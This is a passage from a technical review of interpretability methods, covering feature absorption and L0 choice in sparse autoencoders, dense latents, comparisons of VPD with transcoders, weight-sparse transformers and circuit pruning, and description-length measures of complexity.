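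One latent in the third layer seemed to detect words starting with S. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are right with the share of S-words it finds, was 0.81 out of 1. But it was inactive on the word "short", where a latent for variants of "short" was active instead. That latent's output direction was only about a fifth as closely aligned with the S probe, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Ablating it affected the model's answer far more than ablating any other latent. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the part of the latent aligned with the probe, so the model was using that part.

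To measure how common this was, they counted absorption only when three things were true of a word.

- The probe identified the letter, but every latent the SAE had for that letter was inactive.
- The latent with the largest effect on the answer was at least slightly aligned with the probe.
- That latent's effect was much larger than any other's.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including ones they trained on two other language models. It was more common in SAEs with a lower L0 or a wider dictionary. Their measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses words where the general latent is weakly active or where several latents absorb the feature together. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for SAEs, extends the measure to cover both cases. The original measure also stops working after layer 17, because by then the model has moved information about the letter to a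 later position in the text.

Latents in SAEs with a low L0 were seldom wrong when active but missed many words. Those in SAEs with a high L0 found more words but made more false detections. The best average F1 scores came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second. The best L0 also differed between letters, so Chanin and colleagues caution against treating these ranges as optimal.

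### Choosing the wrong L0

Researchers have mostly treated L0 as a free choice, with lower values giving simpler descriptions and higher values more accurate ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that L0 has a correct value, the average number of features actually present, and that an SAE with any other L0 learns the wrong features.

If too few latents can be active per input, training can favor latents that mix features, because mixing lowers the reconstruction error. Suppose only one latent can be active per input, and half of the inputs that contain the feature (1, 0) also contain a second feature, (0, 1). A latent that reads and writes along (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 1 when both features are present and 0 when only the first is, for an average of 0.5. A latent that reads and writes along the mixed direction (0.8, 0.6) leaves 0.04 when both are present and 0.36 when only the first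 is, for an average of 0.2.

In their first experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned the features perfectly. They started another SAE at the correct solution but gave it an L0 of 1.8, and training moved it away from that solution. Four of its latents each picked up part of the fifth feature, which tended to occur with the features those latents represented. When they changed the data so that the fifth feature tended not to occur with the others, the four latents picked up a negative amount of it. They warn that an SAE for a language model could similarly have a latent for French poetry that contains a meaningless negative amount of "Harry Potter".

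A larger experiment had 50 features and a true L0 of 11. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed features in every latent and had a squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the true features, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by plotting error against L0, which would make the mixed features look better than the true ones. An SAE with an L0 of 18 also mixed features, but many of its latents were correct. When L0 started too high and was lowered to 11 during training, the SAE learned the right features, but an SAE that started with too low an L0 never fully recovered.

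The true L0 of a language model is unknown. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest choosing the L0 at which the latents' output directions overlap least, measured by the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, small sets of latents also worked best as classifiers at the L0 chosen this way. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. The evidence from the language model is indirect, because there is no list of its true features to check against.

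Even setting an SAE's L0 to the correct value doesn't rule out absorption. In the "snake" example, the correct description has an L0 of 0.30, but the absorbed version reproduces every input with an L0 of only 0.25. Allowing an L0 of 0.30 would therefore not favor the correct description.

A strong penalty can also remove the specific latents and keep only the general one. In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) consider a general concept, such as fruit, when k of its specific kinds are present at once. Using the general latent alone saves k − 1 active latents but adds an error of α² for each kind, where α measures how much the kinds differ from the general concept. The general latent alone gives a lower loss when the penalty λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With three kinds and an α of 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. In tests on artificial data, the switch to the general latent happened within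 15% of the predicted threshold in all 30 settings. Zhang and colleagues also call this absorption, although here the specific concepts disappear instead of the general one.

### Training methods that reduce absorption

Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAEs have a series of nested dictionaries, each of which must reproduce the activations without help from latents outside it. Suppose the "S" latent is in the smallest dictionary and the "snake" latent is only in a larger one. The smallest dictionary must then reproduce "snake", (1, 1), by itself. The squared error is 2 if the "S" latent is off and 1 if it is on, so the "S" latent has to stay on. It supplies (1, 0), and the "snake" latent only needs to add (0, 1).

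This works only if the general latent is in a smaller dictionary than the specific one. In a test with artificial features arranged as a tree, a standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the features almost exactly. On Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had less absorption and less overlap between latents than other SAEs, but slightly worse reconstruction.

*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty computed over a whole batch of inputs. For a pair of latents with similar output directions, it squares each latent's activations, sums them over the batch and takes the square root, then adds the two results. The table applies this to a batch of four ordinary S-words and one "snake", assuming output directions of length one.

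| Share of "S" absorbed on "snake" | "S" latent | "Snake" latent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.24 | 1.00 | 3.24 |
| One third | 2.11 | 1.05 | 3.16 |
| All | 2.00 | 1.41 | 3.41 |

The penalty is higher for full absorption than for none, whereas L1 and L0 are lower for full absorption. But it is lowest when about a third of the feature is absorbed, so it doesn't push training all the way to the correct solution. Jin and colleagues' guarantee therefore applies only above a certain degree of absorption. This threshold is lower when the general feature is much more common than the specific one, and is about 11% at the median frequency ratio they measured. In their SAEs with 65,536 latents, 88.1% of the 4,555 pairs that showed absorption met the condition. They report less splitting and absorption with no loss in reconstruction.

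Changes to an SAE's structure can also help, but they may fix one fault of counting and leave another. *Kronecker Factorization Improves Efficiency and Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports less absorption than in a TopK SAE at L0 values of 8, 16, 32 and 64, but about as much feature splitting.

Each of these remedies adds an assumption about features, for example that general ones should work without specific ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that only the reconstruction term in the usual SAE objective is directly tied to the model's behavior. A lower absorption score on first letters is good evidence that a method has fixed a known fault, but weaker evidence about concepts for which nobody knows the right answer.

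### Latents that are active on many tokens

Many SAEs contain latents that are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. These dense latents are hard to interpret from the texts that activate them, and some researchers regard them as faults of training. The penalty discussed in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* is one way to remove them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training method or from the model. They trained an SAE on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B and found the space spanned by its dense latents. When they removed that space from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the space spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.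 The model's activations therefore seem to contain information that is relevant on a large share of tokens.

Dense latents often come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation cannot be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. If the quantity is seldom zero, one of the two is active on almost every token. A rank-one piece of a weight matrix doesn't need a pair, because the input's projection onto its input direction can have either sign.

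Sun and colleagues identified several jobs that dense latents do.

- Some track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text.
- Some follow the current topic of a text. In one text, a pair of latents separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference.
- Some affect how certain the model is about the next token without favoring particular tokens.
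- In layer 25, 21 dense latents raise or lower the probability of many tokens that start with the same letter.
- In early layers, some distinguish nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs from words such as "the" and "in".
- One pair reproduces most of the direction in which the activations vary most.

The evidence for the topic latents comes from steering experiments. The researchers pushed the activations towards one latent of a pair and had a language model judge the resulting text. For the pairs that worked best, the judge usually identified which latent the text matched when given examples from the same context, and labelled only 2% to 5% of cases unclear. With examples from other contexts, it labelled 53% to 80% unclear. This suggests that the latents' meaning depends on the context, which would explain why they look uninterpretable in a list of unrelated examples.

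The 21 first-letter latents are 20% of the dense latents in their layer, so the layer has about 105 dense latents. Because each is active on more than 10% of tokens, together they add at least 10 to the average L0. Discarding them would make the description look much simpler but would leave out information that the model uses.

Sun and colleagues explain fewer than half of the dense latents and suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features. Dense latents are also active together so often that an SAE could find the right space but the wrong directions within it. The retraining experiment supports keeping the space, but it doesn't show that each latent is a meaningful part. VPD's two previous-token pieces, which are necessary at almost every position, are clearer examples of frequently used parts with known functions.

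### Comparing VPD with transcoders

Comparing L0 across methods is harder because their units differ in size and in what they do. Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with two kinds of transcoder on their four-layer language model. A latent in a per-layer transcoder reads the input of one layer of neurons and writes to that layer's output, while a latent in a cross-layer transcoder can write to the outputs of several layers. VPD has separate subcomponents for the matrices before and after each layer's neurons.

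They therefore counted active units per module, active units that contribute to each layer's output, and total active weights. The table shows what these counts would be if every module had 20 active units. It assumes that a cross-layer latent writes to its own layer and all later ones, and it leaves out constants such as biases.

| Count | Per-layer transcoder | Cross-layer transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
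| Active units per module | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Active units per layer's output, on average | 20 | 50 | 40 |
| Active weights in all four layers | 122,880 | 215,040 | 614,400 |

The three methods are equally sparse by the first count, but VPD uses five times as many weights as the per-layer transcoder by the last count. This is because each VPD subcomponent has 3,840 weights, 2.5 times the 1,536 in a per-layer latent, and VPD has twice as many active units, since it uses two matrices per layer.

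Bushnaq and colleagues replaced all four layers of neurons with each method's reconstruction and measured how much the model's prediction loss rose. For a given sparsity, VPD increased the loss least under all three counts, so its advantage doesn't depend on counting its large subcomponents as single units.

None of the three counts includes the original neurons. A transcoder latent takes in a number, becomes active or not depending on that number, and outputs a result, so it includes its own nonlinear step. VPD's subcomponents instead rely on the layer's 3,072 neurons for every nonlinear step. Understanding the whole computation therefore also requires working out what those neurons do with the subcomponents' combined output, which L0 does not count.

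The methods also had different training objectives. VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output, so a test based on the final output favored VPD. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, VPD no longer had a consistent lead. It still did better than the transcoders when the test objective differed from the training objective.

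Training transcoders on the final output made their latents less interpretable. In an odd-one-out test like the one Cao and colleagues used, VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer, and better than those trained on the final output. VPD's score was this high partly because Bushnaq and colleagues ignored importances below 0.1, which they considered noise.

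The transcoders also showed much more feature splitting. Almost all of their latents were in use whether the dictionary had about 4,000 or 32,000, whereas the number of subcomponents VPD used stayed flat as capacity grew. A latent that is inactive on a given input adds nothing to the transcoder's output, so extra narrow latents do no harm. VPD penalises extra narrow subcomponents because its ablation tests switch inactive ones partly back on.

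A short calculation, which comes from neither paper, shows that the same tests don't prevent absorption. The matrix that copies the two features of the "snake" example has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). It is the sum of two rank-one pieces, one with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 1) and (0, 1). On "sun", only the first piece has any effect. On "snake", the first piece outputs zero, so scaling it by any factor changes nothing, and the second piece alone gives the correct output.

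This split passes the strict ablation rule and has a lower L0 and usage frequency than the natural split into one piece per feature. If the two features varied in strength independently, the first piece would no longer output exactly zero on "snake", which would weaken the advantage. Bushnaq and colleagues' capacity test couldn't detect this kind of absorption, because two pieces are in use either way.

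## Counting non-zero weights in sparse transformers

L0 counts whole latents or subcomponents, each of which may contain thousands of weights. Counting individual weights instead gives small numbers only if most weights are zero, which is almost never true of an ordinary trained network. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) therefore trained language models with nearly all weights held at zero in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, and measured a circuit's complexity by its number of nonzero weights.

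### Training with nearly every weight at zero

Gao and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code. At each token position, a transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In most of the models they trained, this vector has 2,048 entries, or channels.

After every training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each matrix by absolute value and set the rest to zero. The share they kept started at 100% and fell steadily over the first half of training, reaching about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A zeroed weight could become non-zero again if a later step made it large enough. They also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

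### Pruning out a circuit

To find the part of a model that does a particular job, the researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one task, the model must close a string with the right kind of quotation mark. In another, it must continue a variable name with `.add` or `+=`, depending on whether the variable holds a set or a string.

They then treat the model as a graph. A node is one neuron, one channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight that connects two nodes. For example, a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel forms a circuit with three nodes and two edges.

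1. Every node gets an on/off switch. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training data, whatever the input.
2. Training adjusts the switches, but not the weights, to lower a combination of the task loss and the number of nodes left on.
3. A search finds how many nodes must stay on for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right token.
4. The researchers count the edges between the remaining nodes and take the geometric mean over the tasks.

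Gao and colleagues reason that a model is easier to understand if each behavior has its own small circuit that a person can follow connection by connection. When a neuron can read from only a few channels, the model is also less able to spread one concept over many channels. The pruning step minimises the number of nodes, but the reported result is the number of edges. They say it would be better to prune edges directly.

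### Circuit size and its cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same prediction loss. At any given task loss, the sparse model's circuits had roughly one-sixteenth as many edges as the dense model's. Removing only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task, so the model depends on those nodes.

Part of the difference in circuit size comes from measuring size in edges. If ten channels feed ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges between them even if only a few matter, while a sparse model has only the few with non-zero weights. Counting nodes avoids this problem. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment on simple English stories and counted nodes. The sparse models had smaller circuits on two tasks that involve matching pronouns to names. On a third task, which involves telling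 questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the reduction was smaller. The advantage therefore doesn't come only from counting edges, but it varies between tasks.

For a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights improves both. (More training text lowered the prediction loss but generally made the circuits larger.)

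A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as a dense model of similar capability, partly because graphics processors are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers. The H100, a common AI chip, performs about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way. Keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is also still difficult.

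### How one model closes a string

In the circuit for closing strings, 12 nodes and 9 edges do the task almost perfectly. For example, after `print("hello`, the model should continue with `")`.

1. At the opening token `("`, one neuron in the first layer acts as a quote detector. It is positive for both single and double quotation marks. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
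2. A later attention head uses the detector as its key and the type of quotation mark as its value.
3. At the last position, the head's query is a positive constant, so the head attends to wherever the key is large, which is the opening quotation mark.
4. The head copies the value from there. A positive value makes `")` more likely, and a negative one makes `')` more likely.

Gao and colleagues checked that the query is effectively constant. Fixing it at one value on all text raised the model's loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for setting it to zero.

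The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them. The researchers hope that someone could find the circuit without knowing the task in advance, because there are so few edges to check. They are less optimistic about a circuit that counts brackets, whose six channels have 283 edges.

### The same function with more edges

The matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 0) has rank one and a single nonzero entry. It doubles the first input and multiplies the second by zero. Rotating its input and output axes by 45 degrees gives the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1). Rotation never changes rank, so the rank is still one, but all four entries are now nonzero.

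Such a rotation can leave what a network computes unchanged. Suppose the original matrix writes to two residual channels and the next layer reads only the first of them, with a weight of 1. Together, the two layers double the first input and use two edges. If we rotate the two channels by 45 degrees and adjust the next layer to match, the first matrix becomes (1.41, 0) and (1.41, 0), and the next layer reads with weights of (0.71, 0.71). The output is still twice the first input, but the two layers now use four edges.

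This doesn't work for neurons, because a ReLU acts on each number separately. It turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The neurons' axes therefore can't be chosen freely. The residual stream of an ordinary transformer has no such step, only a normalisation that hardly depends on the axes, so the number of nonzero weights that read from or write to it depends on an almost arbitrary choice of axes.

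Searching for better axes in a dense model helps only up to a point, because with superposition there are too few channels to give each concept its own axis, however they are rotated. The neurons' axes are fixed but have the same problem. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) compressed a layer in which few neurons are active at once into an ordinary dense layer, and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the original neurons.

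Training a model to be sparse avoids the choice of basis, because the limit on nonzero weights applies to the matrices as written. Rotating the trained model's residual stream would preserve its outputs but fill in its zeros, which would break the limit. Reordering the channels is still allowed because it doesn't change the count.

Gao and colleagues also chose a normalisation step that preserves zeros. GPT-2's usual step first subtracts the average, which turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into (3, −1, −1, −1), and then rescales the result. Their step only rescales, so the same input becomes (2, 0, 0, 0).

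### What happens inside a node

An edge count measures the connections between nodes but not what a node does with its inputs. Suppose a ReLU neuron receives two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights of 1. It outputs their sum if it has no bias, but with a bias of −1 it is active only when both inputs are 1. The neuron has two input edges in either case, because biases don't count as edges.

A circuit's edge count can understate its complexity. For example, the bracket-counting circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. In simplified form it has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the circuit for closing strings, although Gao and colleagues describe counting brackets as the more complex task. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head becomes active only if the average is high enough.

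Suppose the model closes two brackets when the average number of open brackets per token exceeds 0.15, and one otherwise. One open bracket in ten tokens averages 0.1, so the model closes one. Two in ten average 0.2, so it closes two. But two in 100 average only 0.02, so the model should make mistakes on long nested lists. A stray bracket in an earlier comment should also make the model treat a flat list as nested. Gao and colleagues confirmed both predictions. The mistakes come from averaging and applying a threshold, neither of which adds an edge.

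The comparison of 4 edges with 9 isn't exact, because the researchers simplified the bracket circuit by hand. They left out seemingly redundant parts, which contain another 1,217 edges, and rescaled two activations to compensate.

Nodes can also carry information in how strongly they are active. In the bracket circuit, one node has different activation levels outside a list, inside one list, and inside two. Gao and colleagues tested how much such levels matter by restricting every node in a circuit to two values. The results were noisy, but circuits generally tolerated the restriction better in models with more nonzero weights. Models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits, so reducing the number of edges may shift some of the complexity into the nodes.

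A component with many nonzero weights can also be easy to understand. Each of these models includes a dense table that adjusts the next-token predictions based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. Gao and colleagues left it dense because its meaning is simple.

### Do single edges have a meaning?

Counting non-zero weights would work better if each weight took about the same effort to explain. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested whether single weights have short explanations. They set one weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75% of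 the lost performance, restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small dense language model | 0.4% |

These figures include a weight only if its rule held across ten new samples of text. They support the claim that sparse training makes individual weights more meaningful, but most nonzero weights still have no such rule. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so the method would miss weights whose role extends beyond them.

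One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model is active mainly on numbers and has nine input weights. Several of these weights have rules for numbers of different lengths, such as one, two or three digits. "Detects numbers" summarizes the neuron reasonably well but leaves out what each weight contributes.

The importance of single weights also varied widely. Removing some raised the loss by more than 0.001, while removing others changed it by less than 0.000001. An edge count counts them all equally. The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it computes.

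### Small circuits that the model doesn't use

Drori agrees that the pruned circuits look interpretable but argues that they can misrepresent the original model. In one test, Drori pruned a model for a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", took about ten nodes. It is some reassurance that the nonsense task needed a larger circuit, but pruning can evidently assemble a circuit for a task that the model never learned.

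Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". The two names in the pruning examples always had opposite genders, so a circuit could predict the pronoun by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Only the first method works when both names have the same gender. On same-gender sentences, the full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Drori repeated the pruning 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

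Some nodes also changed meaning after pruning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit.

The normalisation before the output helps explain how so few nodes can be enough. Pruning makes the activations smaller, and the normalisation scales them back up, so a few small contributions can have more influence than they had in the full model. Holding the scaling at its original values made the circuits much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in a smaller one.

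Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of their average because this usually gave smaller circuits, so the results don't show directly how many of Gao and colleagues' circuits have the same fault. Drori later suggested that using averages might have been more faithful, though it would have added about 100 nodes to the circuit for matching a pronoun to a name. A commenter who had worked on parameter decomposition recommended removing random or deliberately harmful subsets of nodes, as SPD and VPD do with subcomponents. Nobody has reported whether the sixteen-fold difference holds under such a test.

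### From sparse models to existing dense ones

An edge count for a sparse model describes only that model. To relate such a count to a dense model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them at every layer. Training encouraged the combined models to give the dense model's answer when a run started in one and finished in the other.

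They then changed the sparse model's quote-type channel from double to single and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a channel that helps predict colons had a weaker effect. These two cases show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the edges correspond too.

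In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) work directly on the dense model's weights, approximating each matrix by a product of two sparse matrices. The product introduces a new set of axes between the two matrices, and each axis is a rank-one unit with a limited number of edges.

For one GPT-2 matrix, they compared these units with those from the singular value decomposition and from randomly chosen axes. All the units have rank one. The two alternatives reproduce the matrix exactly, but their circuits needed more edges for the same performance. Part of this difference again comes from how edges are counted, because a dense unit of that matrix has 3,840 edges. The sparse version also keeps the original axes at the matrix's input and output, so its count still depends on them.

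They then replaced all 48 attention and neuron-layer matrices in the smallest GPT-2 model and compared the result with a model trained to be sparse from the start. Both models had 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

| Model | Training text, in tokens | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse factors | 4.2 million | 3.90 |
| Sparse factors, with their nonzero weights retrained | 20.6 million | 3.44 |
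| Sparse from the start | 2.9 billion | 3.45 |

Retraining makes the factors as good as the model trained from scratch, using less than 1% of the text. But it optimizes for predicting text rather than matching the original GPT-2, so it may change how the model works. These matrices are also only about 68% sparse, compared with 99.9% in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) retrained existing models of up to 7 billion weights to use fewer attention links between tokens. GPT-2 kept 0.22% of its links, and its loss rose from 3.48 to about 3.50. A 7-billion-weight model kept 0.44%, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections between attention heads and neuron layers. The paper's "edges" are links between tokens or between whole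 components, so these results don't mean that the weight matrices became sparse.

Whether dense and sparse models use the same circuits is still unclear. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained both kinds of model to write steps of simple logical proofs. They compared the ten most important groups of connections in a dense model with those in a model where 75% of the weights were zero. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 expected by chance. At other levels of sparsity, the overlap exceeded chance by more. In one example they examined closely, the two models followed a similar sequence of steps using different components.

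Gao and colleagues' prediction about long lists also held for dense models of similar capability, which failed to close nested lists when the lists were long. This is some behavioral evidence that the dense models average over brackets too, but another way of counting might also fail on long lists.

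## Description length in bits

Rank, L0 and edge counts have different units. If merging two rank-one pieces leaves fewer parts but makes one of them more complicated, none of these counts can show whether the description became simpler overall. Converting everything into bits makes the comparison possible, and the penalties in APD and VPD are both justified this way. The answer depends on what the description has to contain and on the code used to write it.

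### The shortest description

The minimum description length principle holds that the best explanation of a dataset is its shortest description. *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019) traces the principle to a 1978 paper by Jorma Rissanen. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) presents a version in which the description has two parts, a theory and the data described with the theory's help.

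A list of 900 ones and 100 zeros, in no particular order, takes 1,000 bits to write out digit by digit. The theory "each digit is a one with probability 0.9" might take 10 bits to state, and encoding the list with it takes about 469 more, for a total of 479. A theory that specifies every digit needs no extra bits for the list, but takes 1,000 bits to state. Adding the length of the theory to the length of the encoded list therefore penalises theories that just restate the data.

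The ideal measure under this principle is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. It avoids several of the errors that come from measuring complexity by rank. The table gives approximate values for 768 × 768 matrices, counting 16 bits for each arbitrary number and omitting the few instructions that any such program needs.

| Matrix | Rank | Bits |
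|---|---|---|
| Identity | 768 | almost none |
| Single nonzero entry | 1 | 35 |
| Arbitrary permutation | 768 | 6,260 |
| Random rank-one matrix | 1 | 24,600 |
| Random matrix | 768 | 9.4 million |

By description length, the identity matrix is the simplest, although it has the highest possible rank. The permutation takes 6,260 bits because the program must specify one of the 768! ways to reorder 768 numbers.

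No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every object. If one could, we could write a second program that checks all strings of zeros and ones, starting with the shortest, and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program might be only 10,000 bits long, including a copy of the first. But it would print a string that, by definition, no program of a million bits or fewer can print, so the first program cannot exist. Any compressed version of an object still gives an upper limit on its complexity, but there is no general way to find how far below that limit the true value lies.

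Kolmogorov complexity also depends on the programming language. If an interpreter for language P takes 10,000 bits in language Q, then no object's complexity is more than 10,000 bits higher in Q than in P. This constant hardly matters for an object of a billion bits, but it can determine which of two small components is simpler. If the interpreters take 10,000 bits in both directions, two objects can switch order whenever their complexities differ by less than 20,000 bits, and the permutation and the random rank-one matrix differ by about 18,300. A language could also have a one-letter command for one particular matrix, which would make that matrix simpler than almost anything else.

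Even an exact description length would not measure the amount of computation, because a short program can run for a very long time. The exact length might also be impossible to find. If someone filled a matrix using a random-number generator and a 64-bit seed, a short program could reproduce it, but anyone who saw only the matrix would probably estimate its description length at 9.4 million bits.

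Practical methods therefore fix a simple code in advance and look for the shortest description in that code.

### MDL-SAEs

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied this idea to sparse autoencoders. They imagine sending a model's activations to a friend, to within an agreed error. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once, then the active latents for each token. The decoder's cost becomes negligible over a large dataset, so they count only the latents, which take at most about

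L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits per token. D is the number of latents in the dictionary, so log₂ D bits say which latent is active, and B bits give its activation.

A published SAE trained on GPT-2, with an L0 of 65, 25,000 latents and 7 bits per activation, has a description length of 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 activations directly at the same precision would take 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary so large that every activation vector has its own latent and L0 is 1. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for such a dictionary, assuming one latent for each possible 128-token text. But this figure multiplies the 7 bits for the activation by the 1,999 bits for the index, whereas their formula adds them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, so the ordinary SAE still has the shortest description, but by a much smaller margin.

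The comparison isn't quite fair, as they note, because the SAE reproduces only 93% of the variance in the activations, while the other two codes are exact. Leaving out the decoder also has a large effect in the opposite direction. If every vector has its own latent, sending the dictionary means sending every vector, which again takes 5,376 bits per token. The decoder adds a negligible number of bits per token only if the dictionary stops growing while the dataset keeps growing.

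Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs of different widths on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, to see which dictionary size gives the shortest description. The SAEs had different L0 values but about the same reconstruction error. An intermediate width gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes that could belong to several digits. Narrower dictionaries needed many active latents per image, so most of the bits encoded their activations, and the latents were small fragments of digits. Wider dictionaries had few active latents per image, but each took more bits to identify, and the latents resembled whole digits from the dataset. Choosing the SAE with the lowest L0 would have meant choosing the widest dictionary, which comes closest to memorising the images.

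Ayonrinde and colleagues also used bits to decide when an SAE should have a separate latent for a combination of features. A latent that is active with probability p takes, on average,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per input to report as on or off. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An SAE could have one latent for each feature, or three latents for "A only", "B only" and "both".

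| Inputs with both features | L0, two latents | L0, three latents | Bits, two latents | Bits, three latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.938 | 0.954 |
| 2% | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.938 | 0.946 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.938 | 0.859 |

Using three latents always lowers L0, but it lowers the number of bits only when the features occur together often enough. Minimizing description length therefore rules out some of the splitting that minimizing L0 encourages.

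This advantage exists only because the code encodes each latent separately. Both dictionaries distinguish the same four cases (neither feature, A only, B only and both), so a code that used information about which latents occur together would need the same number of bits for either dictionary. Ayonrinde and colleagues keep the latents separate because, they argue, people can understand a dictionary only if they can interpret each latent without checking the others, a requirement they call independent additivity. Without it, the shortest description might be something like a zip file, which nobody can read. The bit count therefore reflects a judgement about human readers as well as the structure of the data.

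The choice of code also determines whether description length favors absorption. In the earlier example, 25% of inputs start with S and 5% are the word "snake". If the sender reports the two latents separately, the message takes 1.098 bits per input without absorption and 1.008 bits with it, so this code favors absorption, as L0 does. Ayonrinde and colleagues propose arranging related latents, such as those for animals and birds, in a tree. The sender first reports whether the general latent is active, and reports on the specific one only if the general one is active. In the "snake" example, this takes 0.992 bits per input, fewer than either separate code, and both latents keep their natural meanings.

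Ayonrinde and colleagues used description length only to choose among SAEs they had already trained, which requires training many of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also uses description length, measuring how concise an SAE's explanation is by the number of bits needed to describe its latents. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) studies dictionaries of visual concepts whose latents are active in blocks. It counts more of the message than the 2024 formula does, summing the bits for naming the active blocks, the values inside them, the remaining error and each token's share of the dictionary. Naming the blocks takes the most bits. The description was shortest for blocks of two to four dimensions, which suggests that one-dimensional parts are not always the simplest choice.

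### From bits to rank in APD

Braun and colleagues derived APD's penalties from a similar message. For each input, the message specifies how strongly each component affects the output, but it doesn't include the components' weights. The derivation starts with rank-one components and has four steps.

1. Reporting the strengths of all C components at α bits each takes Cα bits. With 10,000 components and 16 bits per strength, that is 160,000 bits.
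2. If few components are active, it is cheaper to list only those. Each takes log₂ C bits for its index and α bits for its strength. With 205 active components, the total is about 6,000 bits.
3. If two rank-one components are almost always active together, they can share an index. The cost falls from 2 log₂ C + 2α to log₂ C + 2α, a saving of 13.3 bits.
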